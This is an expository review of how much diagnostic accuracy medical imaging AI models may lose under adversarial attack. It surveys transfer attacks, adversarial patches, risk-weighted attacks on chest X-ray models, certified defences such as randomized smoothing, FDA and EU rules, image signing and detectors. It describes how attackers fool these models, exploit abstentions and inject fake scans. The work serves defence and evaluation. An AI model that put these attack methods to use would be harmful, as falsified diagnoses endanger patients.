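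They also tried adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns that cover part of the picture. The attacker computes one patch in advance and can place it on any image, so he needs no access to the individual file. Accuracy fell below 1% with patches built using the model itself and below 10% with patches built using a substitute model. Patches cut from ordinary medical images left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. In one of the hypothetical cases, an ophthalmologist sticks an adversarial patch to the camera lens. A drift figure measured with faint pixel changes does not measure the effect of that attack, or of a dermatologist holding the camera at an angle that confuses the model.

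Each of these falls would exceed any limit a clinician might propose. However, the substitute models made the attacks easier because they shared the target's architecture and, as Bortsova and colleagues point out about the earlier medical studies in general, its training data. An outsider trying to fool a commercial product would probably have neither.

Bortsova and colleagues measured how much that matters using three public collections: 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small pictures of lymph node tissue used to detect breast cancer that has spread. They set part of each collection aside for testing and split the rest into two halves, with no patient in both. They trained the target model on the first half. They trained the attacker's substitute on the first half, the second half, or half of the second half, with either the same architecture as the target or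 a different one.

The attacker could not send images to the target model and see its outputs. The budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels in an 8-bit image. Bortsova and colleagues chose it as the largest change that still looked subtle to them in all three kinds of image. The table gives the target model's AUC, averaged over two attack methods and two architectures.

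| Attacker's substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, half as many other images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
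| Different architecture, half as many other images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The retinal models lost 42 points of AUC to the best-informed of these attackers and 6 points to the worst-informed. With a drift limit of ten points, they would pass or fail depending on which attacker the threat model assumed. The gap may be wider in practice, because the "other images" came from the same collection as the target's. A company's private scans would differ more from anything an outsider could download.

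The developer's choices mattered as much as the attacker's resources. Many medical models are first trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and then on the medical task. In the retinal task, this pre-training raised the AUC on clean images from 0.86 to 0.94 but made the models much easier to attack. When the attacker's substitute had the same pre-training, architecture and medical images, the attack lowered the AUC to 0.00, meaning that every diseased image scored lower than every healthy one. A substitute with a different architecture still lowered it to 0.24, while one without the pre-training lowered it only to 0.80. In the lymph node task, pre-training did not improve performance on clean images, and the pre-trained models resisted attack better than the others when target and substitute had the same architecture (AUC 0.61 against 0.41).

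Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers of security-critical systems consider giving up such standard components, unless the loss of performance is significant. For the retinal models, giving them up lowers AUC on clean images by eight points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. If the clean and attacked AUCs are averaged in proportion to the share of images attacked, which is a crude guide to scale, the pre-trained model has the higher average until that share reaches about 15%. Bortsova and colleagues would decide case by case, according to the likelihood and consequences of an attack, which is the position of this whole school.

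Under attack, the AUC of their retinal models trained from scratch on a tenth of the data fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. This result is less impressive than it looks, because an AUC of 0.61 is not far above chance and the models had little performance to lose.

Bortsova and colleagues offer two questions to help developers decide whether any of this applies to them. Might users have a motive, financial or otherwise, to manipulate the system's output? Could they manipulate its input without detection? If both answers are yes, the developer should add defences, vary the design, and keep the architecture and the details of the training data from the public, but the methods and data descriptions used to evaluate the system should stay open.

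The advice on secrecy works better against outsiders than against the people with a motive to cheat. A dishonest dermatologist or insurer is a customer who can run thousands of images through the product and see the answers, which the experiments did not allow. Bortsova and colleagues themselves note that attackers with financial motives would already be inside the health-care system. Design details can also leak, which could increase the drift from 6 points to 42 without any change to the model. The white-box tests that Carlini and colleagues recommend avoid this problem because they assume the attacker already knows the design. Security specialists thus agree that the limit should depend on the threat, but some would measure drift against the most likely attacker and others against the worst.

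### Weighing errors by disease

Accuracy and AUC treat all errors alike. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) argue that this does not suit chest X-rays, because a single film may show several diseases, radiologists disagree about which ones, and some confusions are worse than others. Of the 16 peer-reviewed papers they examined on attacks against chest X-ray models, nine tested only binary classification and none used more than one dataset. Their own study covered three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases, mostly using PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 25 steps.

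To allow for several diseases and for disagreement, they score the model's k highest-ranked diseases instead of a single answer:

k-robust accuracy = (diseases in both the true top k and the attacked model's top k) / k

Suppose the reference labels for a film are fluid around the lung, a partly collapsed lung and an infiltrate. Under attack, the model ranks a partly collapsed lung first, fluid second and a nodule third. With k = 3, the film scores two-thirds. With k = 1, it may score zero, even though the model's first answer is a disease the patient has.

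The choice of k changed which model looked best. On X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), when the attacker had full access to the model, the network trained on NIH images had the highest accuracy at k = 1, with 13.8%. At k = 3 it scored 21.4%, and a network trained on the PadChest collection led with 34.9%. Rankings differed even more across other measures. In one set of attacks, a third network was the most robust by two measures of error in the scores, although none of its top answers were right.

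Ghamizi and colleagues base risk on how often diseases occur together. Infiltrates and partial lung collapse often appear on the same film, so a model that confuses them makes an understandable mistake, but infiltrates and air in the chest cavity rarely appear together. The researchers built a matrix, C, with high values for pairs of diseases that seldom occur together. The attack pushes the model towards the diseases least likely to accompany the one it first reported. The risk score is the sum of the attacked model's scores for all diseases, each multiplied by its value in C.

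Attackers with this aim reduced accuracy more than attackers who wanted any error. The NIH network's accuracy at k = 1 was 13.8% against the ordinary attack and 2.7% against the risk-based one. For a network trained on the combined collections, accuracy at k = 3 was 32.1% against the ordinary attack and 11.1% against the risk-based one. Testing with only the ordinary attack would have overstated the two networks' accuracy about fivefold and threefold, respectively.

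Ghamizi and colleagues' idea is more useful than their figures. They published accuracy under attack without the clean accuracy on the same measure, so readers can't calculate the drift. The NIH network scored between 13.8% and 15.8% regardless of which of six networks the attacker used to build the images. Either the attacks transferred almost perfectly, or the network ranked most of these films wrongly before any attack. In another test, accuracy at k = 1 rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew, even though a larger budget should only help the attacker. They suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

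Rarity is also a poor stand-in for harm, because how often two diseases occur together doesn't determine whether they need similar treatment. The matrix doesn't cover the error that clinicians probably fear most, the removal of a dangerous disease from the answer. Ghamizi and colleagues mention similarity of treatment as another basis for the weights. A table in which clinicians set out the consequences for each disease would suit the security argument better.

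### One model in two jobs

An invented example shows how this reasoning could produce a numerical limit. A chest X-ray model detects 90% of tuberculosis cases on clean images. One hospital uses it to triage the radiologist's worklist. A screening centre uses the same model on its own and sends home everyone the model clears.

The evaluator first decides how much extra harm to tolerate among the people an attacker targets, say five serious harms per 1,000 diseased patients with altered images. She then estimates how often a missed case leads to serious harm in each setting. The limit follows by division:

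drift limit for sensitivity = tolerated harm per attacked patient / harm per missed case

Suppose a film that the sorter misses waits until the next day, and 1 in 50 such delays does serious harm. The limit is then 0.005 / 0.02, or 25 percentage points. If 1 in 4 patients whom the screener wrongly clears comes to serious harm, the limit is 0.005 / 0.25, or 2 percentage points.

She also has to choose the attacker for the test. Nobody earns anything from the order of a worklist, so she might test the sorter against an intruder with a substitute model. But an applicant whose visa depends on a clear film has a reason to hide his disease, and perhaps to bribe someone at the centre who can run the model all day, so she has to test the screener against that insider.

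| | Worklist sorter | Autonomous screener |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a miss | Radiologist reads the film later | Patient goes home untreated |
| Serious harm per missed case | 1 in 50 | 1 in 4 |
| Drift limit | 25 points | 2 points |
| Attacker in the test | Outsider with a substitute model | Insider who can run the model |
| Measured drift (invented) | 6 points | 40 points |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

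The sorter's generous limit is fragile. A drift of 25 points would leave sensitivity at 65%, so an evaluator who also applied a clinical floor would reject the model at a much smaller drift. If the disease were a brain haemorrhage and 1 delay in 5 did serious harm, the sorter's limit would fall to 2.5 points, almost the same as the screener's.

False alarms can hurt patients whose images nobody has altered. Suppose the sorter normally flags 5 films, and an attacker makes it flag 50 healthy ones too. An urgent film then has an average of 27 others ahead of it instead of 2. At four minutes a film, the wait grows from 8 minutes to 108, although the model's sensitivity has not changed. The sorter therefore needs a limit on specificity as well.

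The arithmetic is simple, but three of its inputs are judgements: the tolerated harm, the harm per missed case and the choice of attacker. Doctors can study the harm per missed case, but there are no data to support the other two. A manufacturer allowed to choose the attacker can make almost any model pass.

### What regulators and standards require

US regulators already reason in much the same way about medical devices in general. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, FDA says that the protection a device needs depends on its intended use, its data interfaces, where it is used, how exploitable its vulnerabilities are, and the risk of harm to patients if someone exploits them. The document explicitly covers devices that contain AI. Most of it is recommendation, but since March 2023 a statute has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to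 submit cybersecurity information when they seek authorisation.

FDA gives the example of a simple thermometer, which needs few security controls if it connects to nothing but many more if it feeds a safety-critical control system or joins a network. FDA also wants manufacturers to plan for the worst conditions they expect, such as the least secure hospital network, and to treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a foreseeable failure. Adversarial examples have been widely known for over a decade, so a manufacturer would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable.

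Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by its severity and probability, following the international standard ISO 14971. FDA treats security risk management as a separate process because the possible harms and the factors to assess may differ. Its list of factors includes exploitability but has no separate entry for the probability of an attack. FDA was more direct in the 2023 edition, stating that past data cannot supply the likelihood of an incident and telling manufacturers to assess exploitability instead. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, FDA made the 2026 changes under its Level 2 procedure for minor revisions, and they included aligning the text with new quality-management rules. In its use of exploitability, US policy is close to the security view. However, exploitability has no natural unit, and a rating of "high" or "low" does not translate into percentage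 points of sensitivity.

FDA addressed AI more specifically in a draft guidance dated 7 January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on FDA draft Guidance on Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the threats it names include model evasion, the kind of attack at issue here, as well as data poisoning and data leakage. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, by the law firm Hunton, describes the draft as a supplement to the general cybersecurity guidance. In July 2026 FDA still listed the draft as not for implementation.

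Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model err. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not specify how far accuracy may fall under attack. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that entered into force that month postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices.

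China's device regulator published a review guideline for AI medical devices in 2022. Under the guideline, applicants assess an algorithm's robustness along with its misses and false alarms.

The technical standards mostly concern how a manufacturer works. FDA refers companies to two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96, on fitting security and safety assessments together so that a control for one kind of risk does not create another. It also lists IEC 81001-5-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, as a possible framework for developing secure products. A company that follows all three still has to decide for itself how many missed cancers under attack are too many.

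No numerical drift limit was found in the two FDA documents, Article 15, the Chinese guideline or the three standards. A reviewer can still ask for evidence of robustness in a particular application. Without a published figure, the manufacturer has to propose a limit and justify the threat model behind it.

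## The view that only a proven bound should count

A manufacturer that bases its limit on a threat model has to guess what attackers will know and how well they will search. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, the same retinal models lost 6 or 42 points of AUC depending on what the attacker knew about them. To avoid this guesswork, advocates of certification want a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer, whoever makes it.

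Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if a model withstands an attack, this shows only that the attack found no harmful change. One may still exist, and a better search may find it. Stronger attackers later broke many of the defences that had looked sound. According to *RRISE* (2026), a certificate holds for any change within its radius, no matter what caused it.

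The argument is stronger in medicine. A hospital may use the same model for years while attack methods improve, and a regulator can't repeat the test each time someone publishes a better attack. A proof that covers every change an attacker can make still holds if he tries repeatedly or learns the model's design. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo et al., 2023) points out that models which outline organs and tumours already win regulatory approval, while certified defences for them are lacking. Someone who accepts these points could easily conclude that only proven performance should count towards approval.

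### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answers can carry such a proof. Other researchers had proposed it earlier. Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that it can justify, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size photographs. The software classifies many noisy copies of the image and lets them vote:

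1. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, which means shifting every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with spread σ. At σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the spread is about 64 of the 255 grey levels, so the picture looks very grainy.
2. It classifies a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and takes the most frequent answer as the provisional winner.
3. It classifies a large number of fresh copies, typically 100,000, and counts the votes for that winner. Counting the first batch again would bias the result towards whichever answer got lucky.
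4. From the count it calculates p, a lower confidence bound on the winner's true share of the vote. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments the confidence level was 99.9%.
5. If p is above one half, it certifies the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A share of 0.5 gives 0, and a share of 0.98 gives 2.05.

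Suppose about 98,140 of 100,000 noisy copies of a mammogram are classified as "cancer". The lower bound p is then 0.98, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 2.05, or about 0.51. No perturbation with an L2 size below 0.51 can change the smoothed model's answer. An attacker could change one pixel by 130 grey levels, or a hundred pixels by 13 each, and the answer would still be "cancer". The familiar attack that changes every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by 2/255 has an L2 size of 1.76, so this certificate doesn't cover it.

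The proof rests on how much the noise overlaps. The noise is far larger than the attack, so most noisy copies of the attacked image could just as well have been noisy copies of the clean one, and the two votes can't differ much. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how much. Among all the classifiers that would give the winner a share p on the clean image, they looked for the one that would suit the attacker best. It turns out to be a simple one, with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack. Against that classifier, a change of size d lowers the winner's share to

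Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

In the worst case, a change of size 0.25 to the mammogram would lower the vote for cancer from 98% to 85%, and a change of 0.5 would lower it to 52%. At 0.51 the vote reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends. A real network's diagnosis may stay the same under larger changes, but nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The argument assumes nothing about the network, which is why it applies to models too large to analyse directly.

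### Samples, abstentions and noise

The number of copies limits the radius even when all the votes agree, because a finite number of votes can't prove that the true share is 100%. With n unanimous votes and 99.9% confidence, the lower bound p on that share is 0.001 to the power 1/n.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | p | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
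| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Using a thousand times more computing makes the certified radius two and a half times as large. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per photograph on one graphics card, and *RRISE* gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 photographs this way. Methods that need less computing are appearing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes tests on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, though on the tiny pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection.

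A hospital wouldn't have to run the full certification for each patient. The developer can certify a test set once, and the hospital can then classify each scan from a hundred copies, which took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds. With fewer copies, the classifier abstains more often because the vote is more often too close to call. In their experiments, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

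An attacker can also exploit abstentions. Cohen and colleagues note that he can craft a change just inside the certified radius that splits the vote almost evenly, so that the software keeps abstaining. The chance that it gives a wrong answer there is still limited to the small error probability the developer has set. If a radiologist reads every scan on which the software abstains, the attack takes up staff time, but if the clinic files those scans as normal, the certificate doesn't protect patients from missed diagnoses.

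Choosing σ is harder. For a given p, doubling the noise doubles the radius, but noise also hides detail the network needs, so p falls. If doubling σ to 0.5 lowered p for the mammogram from 0.98 to 0.80, the radius would shrink from 0.51 to 0.42. Developers usually train the network on noisy images to reduce this effect, but they can't remove it. The following figures are Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet, at the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

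| L2 radius | Best σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Raising the noise from the lowest level to the highest reduced accuracy on unattacked images by 23 percentage points. ImageNet has a thousand categories, so these figures are a poor guide to a model that chooses between two diagnoses, but the same trade-off applies to any smoothed model.

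### From certified images to a ceiling on drift

A certificate describes one image. To get a figure for a diagnostic model, an evaluator can apply the definition of certified accuracy to the diseased cases alone. Certified sensitivity at radius r is the share of diseased test images that the model flags as diseased with a certified radius of at least r. No attack smaller than r can push sensitivity on those images below that figure, so

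drift in sensitivity ≤ clean sensitivity − certified sensitivity at r

Take an invented test set of 200 diseased images.

| Requirement | Images that meet it | Sensitivity | Ceiling on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected when clean | 180 | 90% | – |
| Detected, with R of at least 0.25 | 170 | 85% | 5 points |
| Detected, with R of at least 0.5 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |

With a drift limit of ten points, the model passes for attacks up to 0.25 and fails for attacks up to 0.5. On the strict view, it fails at 0.5 because nobody can rule out a loss of 15 points, even if the best attack anyone can build takes away only three. Certified specificity needs a separate calculation on the healthy images.

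The result can look better than it is for two reasons. First, the formula uses the smoothed model's clean sensitivity. If the original network detected 94% of cases before the developer added the noise, smoothing has already lowered sensitivity by four points, which affects patients even when nobody attacks. An evaluator should therefore compare the certified figure with the original network as well. Second, the proof covers only the 200 images in the test set, so the sensitivity among future patients is still an estimate subject to sampling error. For 150 out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 80%.

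Certificates can also help against an attacker who picks his cases, a problem that average drift hides. If the certified radius around the image that arrives at the clinic is 0.5, and someone has altered the original by less than that, the original would have had the same answer. An insurer could certify each photograph that a dermatologist submits and send those with a small radius, which would tend to include borderline moles, to a human reviewer. This is slow, at nearly two minutes of computing per image, but the delay is minor compared with the cost of surgery.

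A certificate proves that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. A model that mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole may have a large certified radius for that wrong answer. Certified sensitivity addresses this by counting only correct answers, but in the clinic nobody yet knows which answer is correct.

The proof also doesn't determine how many points of sensitivity a model may lose, or what radius and kind of change the certificate should cover. A certificate in the L2 norm doesn't cover an adversarial patch on the camera lens or a photograph of another patient. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, mention variants that certify against patches or rotations, but each covers only its own kind of change. A threat model that relies on certification therefore needs no assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and skill,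 but it still needs them about what the attacker can do to the image. Some researchers within the field also criticize the view, as in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025).

### Certified outlines of organs and lesions

Laousy and colleagues published what they describe as the first certified results for medical segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an organ or a lesion. Their method builds on work by Fischer and colleagues, who treated segmentation as classifying each pixel separately.

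Smoothing each pixel separately creates two problems. If the certificate for the whole image is only as good as that of its weakest pixel, a single doubtful pixel makes it useless. Errors also accumulate, since a 512 × 512 image has 262,144 pixels and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each could mean about 260 false ones per image. Fischer and colleagues solved the first problem by letting the model abstain on any pixel whose winning class doesn't have a probability clearly above a threshold τ. All remaining pixels share one radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(τ). They addressed the second with a standard statistical correction that holds the chance of any false certificate in the whole image to the chosen level. Laousy and colleagues set τ at 0.75. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67, noise levels (σ) of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 gave them fixed radii of 0.17, 0.34 and 0.67.

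Laousy and colleagues' own addition was a denoiser, a diffusion model placed in front of the segmentation network. A segmentation network trained on noisy images has to learn both to ignore the noise and to find the organ, and it becomes worse at reading clean images. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it, so one can also estimate the clean version of a noisy X-ray. The segmentation network then needs no training on noise. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to any classifier, and the denoiser and the network together count as one. The researchers took an existing denoiser trained on everyday images and found that it worked on medical ones.

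They tested the method on five public datasets: three of chest X-rays (247, 138 and 662 images), one of skin lesions (2,694) and one of colonoscopies (612), keeping a fifth of each for testing. They measured success by the Dice score, twice the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of the areas inside the two outlines. A perfect match scores 1. These are the strongest of three networks' scores on the smallest structures they examined and two larger ones, from the set of 247 chest X-rays.

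| | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Pixels without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, no smoothing | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Certified at R = 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| Certified at R = 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| Certified at R = 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

The lungs and heart lost 0.07 between the clean image and the largest radius, while the clavicles lost 0.65. Laousy and colleagues attribute the difference to size and suspect that the denoiser removes fine detail. This is discouraging for diagnosis, because early tumours are usually smaller than clavicles.

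The denoiser helped at high noise. At the largest radius, a network trained on noisy images without the denoiser had certified scores of 0.07 for lungs, 0.02 for the heart and zero for clavicles. At the smallest radius, that network was slightly better than the new method, with 0.83 for clavicles against 0.78, but its score for lungs on clean images had fallen to 0.91. For skin lesions, the new method's certified scores were 0.85, 0.83 and 0.77 at the three radii. Scores also depended on the choice of network. On the largest X-ray set, the strongest network still scored 0.90 for lungs at R = 0.67, and the weakest scored 0.04.

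The clean and certified scores come from different versions of the network, so the difference between them is not a ceiling on drift. The clean score comes from running the network once on an image without noise, and the certified score comes from the smoothed version. The network trained on noise scored 0.91 for lungs on clean images and 0.96 when certified at 0.17, which would be impossible if the second figure were the worst case of the first. Abstentions may inflate the certified score further, because Laousy and colleagues ignore the abstain class when they calculate it. If that means leaving those pixels out of the count, then a model that correctly marks 700 pixels of a 1,000-pixel clavicle, misses 100 and abstains on 200 scores 0.93. Counting the abstentions as misses would lower the score to 0.82.

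### Certified medical classifiers

For classification, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues certified medical vision-language models in *PromptSmooth*. These models compare an image with a short sentence for each possible diagnosis and pick the sentence that fits best. Retraining one on noisy images would take large medical datasets and a lot of computing, so *PromptSmooth* leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the strings of numbers that represent the words. The "few-shot" version tunes these numbers on 16 labelled images per class with noise added. The "zero-shot" version tunes them afresh for each incoming image, so that the model's answers to 100 noisy copies become more confident and consistent. The full method combines the two.

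The table gives results for 500 images from a nine-class collection of bowel tissue slides, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Each ceiling is clean accuracy minus certified accuracy.

| L2 radius | Few-shot: clean accuracy | Few-shot: certified accuracy | Few-shot: ceiling on drift | Full method: ceiling on drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.2% | 78.2% | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.25 | 81.2% | 67.6% | 13.6 points | 1.0 point |
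| 0.5 | 75.6% | 52.2% | 23.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 1.0 | 50.4% | 26.4% | 24.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 1.5 | 50.4% | 17.6% | 32.8 points | 8.4 points |

The proof probably doesn't cover the full method's apparent breakthrough, a drift of under two points at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to a single fixed classifier, but the software retunes the prompts for every image. An attacked image therefore gets different prompts from the clean one, which in effect makes a different classifier, and the clean image's certificate doesn't apply to it. The tuning also rewards agreement among the noisy copies whether or not they agree on the right answer, and that raises p. To repair the proof, the software would have to repeat the tuning for each of the 10,000 copies. The few-shot version's columns are the reliable ones because its prompts are fixed before any patient's image arrives.

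By that standard, the few-shot model would meet a limit of five points only at a radius of 0.1, which an attacker could reach by changing 100 pixels by two or three grey levels each. Its results are still better than those Hussein and colleagues got by placing a diffusion denoiser in front of the same model. That approach reached a certified accuracy of 41.0% at a radius of 0.5, against 52.2% for the few-shot version. It took 4 minutes and 40 seconds per image, compared with 42 seconds for the full method.

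Results were worse on chest X-rays. On a COVID-19 dataset with two classes, the few-shot model had 66.8% accuracy on clean images and 58.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1. At 0.75 the figures were 52.0% and 42.8%, and guessing would score 50%. On a pneumonia dataset with three classes, clean accuracy was between 34.0% and 41.4%, where guessing would score 33%. For COVID-19 at a radius of 0.75, the full method's upper bound on drift was 0.4 points, from 53.0% to 52.6%. Even if that proof were valid, it would guarantee the stability of a model that is barely more accurate than guessing. A limit on proven drift, like any other drift limit, therefore needs to be paired with a minimum level of performance. Hussein and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show how many of the certified answers concern patients with disease.

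Newer medical models often write out an answer instead of choosing from a list, which makes a vote harder to count. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles this by using a second program to group the answers, for example by meaning. The certificate then depends on a bound on that program's error rate.

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images. They used almost 89,000 image-question pairs covering eight types of imaging, including CT, ultrasound and skin photographs. With ordinary training, the model answered about 95% of questions correctly on clean images and about 25% under a PGD attack. After training on attacked images, the version that writes out its reasoning scored 91.5% on clean images and 84.5% under attack, a drift of seven points.

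Pramana and colleagues promise certified guarantees in their abstract and set out the theorem and procedure in their method section, but they report no certified accuracy at any radius. They explain that certification still takes too much computation for models of this size, since the model has to produce a whole answer for each noisy copy of the input, and they call scaling it up to real medical workloads an open problem. Their seven points are therefore an empirical result against PGD, the only kind of attack they tried. An evaluator who accepts only proven bounds would have to treat the model's performance under attack as unknown.

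## The view that the limit belongs to the whole clinical system

Even a perfect certificate covers only one step in a patient's care, from the image that reaches the model to the model's answer. It can't show that the image belongs to the right patient, that the scanner was in focus, or that anyone checked the result. Supporters of a system-wide limit argue that errors at all of these steps harm patients. They would limit the errors of the whole chain of scanner, network, software and clinicians, and count the model's drift as part of that total. A large drift could then be acceptable in a hospital with strong safeguards, but without them even a model with no drift could be dangerous.

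### Harm without fooling the model

An intruder in a hospital's image archive can swap two patients' scans or insert a fake without computing a gradient. If he replaces a healthy woman's chest X-ray with one that shows a tumour, the model correctly reports the tumour in the image, but the diagnosis is wrong for her. The model's drift is zero, and robustness tests exclude this attack because it exceeds the perturbation budget.

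Convincing fake X-rays no longer take much skill to make. In a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues used 264 X-rays, half of them real and half made by ChatGPT or RoentGen, an open-source image generator. SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can’t Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake* reports that only 41% of the 17 radiologists noticed the fakes unprompted. Once they knew that some images were fake, they sorted 75% correctly on average, and more experienced radiologists did no better. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports Tordjman's warning that hackers could inject such images into a hospital's network to manipulate diagnoses. In *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends, 2026), a report from that year's European Congress of Radiology, Cuocolo describes a subtler form of blackmail, in which an attacker could corrupt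 a small share of a hospital's files and leave the staff unable to tell which ones were genuine.

Ordinary image variation also affects far more patients than an attacker is likely to. Fornell notes in *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that changes in equipment, protocols or patients can affect a product after a hospital installs it. Suppose a hospital reads 100,000 scans a year and 2% are blurred enough to lower accuracy on them by 20 percentage points. The blur causes 400 extra errors, while an attacker who alters 50 scans and succeeds every time causes 50. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this someone responsible for all the patients might fix the blur first.

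### Signed images and restricted access

A digital signature can expose both a substituted scan and a faint pixel attack. When the scanner saves an image, its software computes a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and signs it with a secret key. Before the diagnostic model reads the image, the receiving software computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if even one pixel has changed by one grey level, so the software can reject an altered image without anyone having to choose a perturbation budget.

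The signature protects an image only from the moment of signing. If a dishonest doctor sticks an adversarial patch on the lens, the camera will sign the resulting photograph as genuine. Routine compression or resizing also breaks the signature, so a hospital has to check the original file first or let each processing program sign its own output. The second option requires more signing keys, which a thief could steal.

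The image-level encryption described in the University of East Anglia's *How chaos theory could turn every NHS scan into its own fortress* keeps stolen scans unreadable, but secrecy alone doesn't prove where an image came from. Tordjman's team suggests invisible watermarks, which embed a mark of ownership in the image. Cuocolo told the congress that watermarking adds cost and delay, which matters when a scan is urgent.

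Access controls are meant to keep attackers away from the files altogether. In its *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the American College of Radiology (2026) tells practices to encrypt data in storage and in transit, admit only approved devices and authenticated users, and keep logs that an auditor can check. It recommends multifactor authentication where feasible. Its list of data-security measures doesn't include signatures.

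Such controls reduce the number of people who can attack, but they can fail. The Irish health service lost its IT systems nationwide in 2021 after someone clicked on a phishing email at an administrative workstation. As Behrends recounts, the ransomware had spread unnoticed for weeks, and normal service took months to return. Access controls also do little to stop an attack by an insurer or dermatologist who is entitled to handle the image.

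### Detectors of altered images

If an altered image gets through, a second program can check it for alterations before the diagnostic model classifies it. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested five such detectors on CT scans of lung nodules, mammograms and brain MRI. Two were neural networks, ResNet and DenseNet, that took the image itself as input. The other three were simpler statistical classifiers that used features extracted by a DenseNet.

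The diagnostic models had clean accuracies of 75.4% for CT, 76.4% for mammograms and 92.4% for MRI. A PGD attack with a budget of 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, about one grey level, reduced these to 25.6%, 23.9% and 7.65%. The two accuracies for each type of scan add up to about 100%, which suggests that the attack reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones, even for CT and mammograms, where accuracy fell by only about 50 points.

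Joel and colleagues trained the detectors on clean images and on images altered by BIM, a close relative of PGD. The table shows the share of images that each detector correctly identified as clean or attacked in a test set with equal numbers of both. The first figure in each cell is for a BIM budget of 0.004 and the second for 0.008.

| Detector | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.2%, 99.3% | 100%, 100% | 85.8%, 88.4% |
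| DenseNet | 98.4%, 99.1% | 98.7%, 100% | 75.8%, 91.7% |
| Logistic regression | 87.6%, 92.3% | 69.8%, 83.0% | 87.0%, 95.3% |
| Support vector machine | 86.9%, 91.4% | 68.7%, 80.6% | 81.3%, 84.1% |
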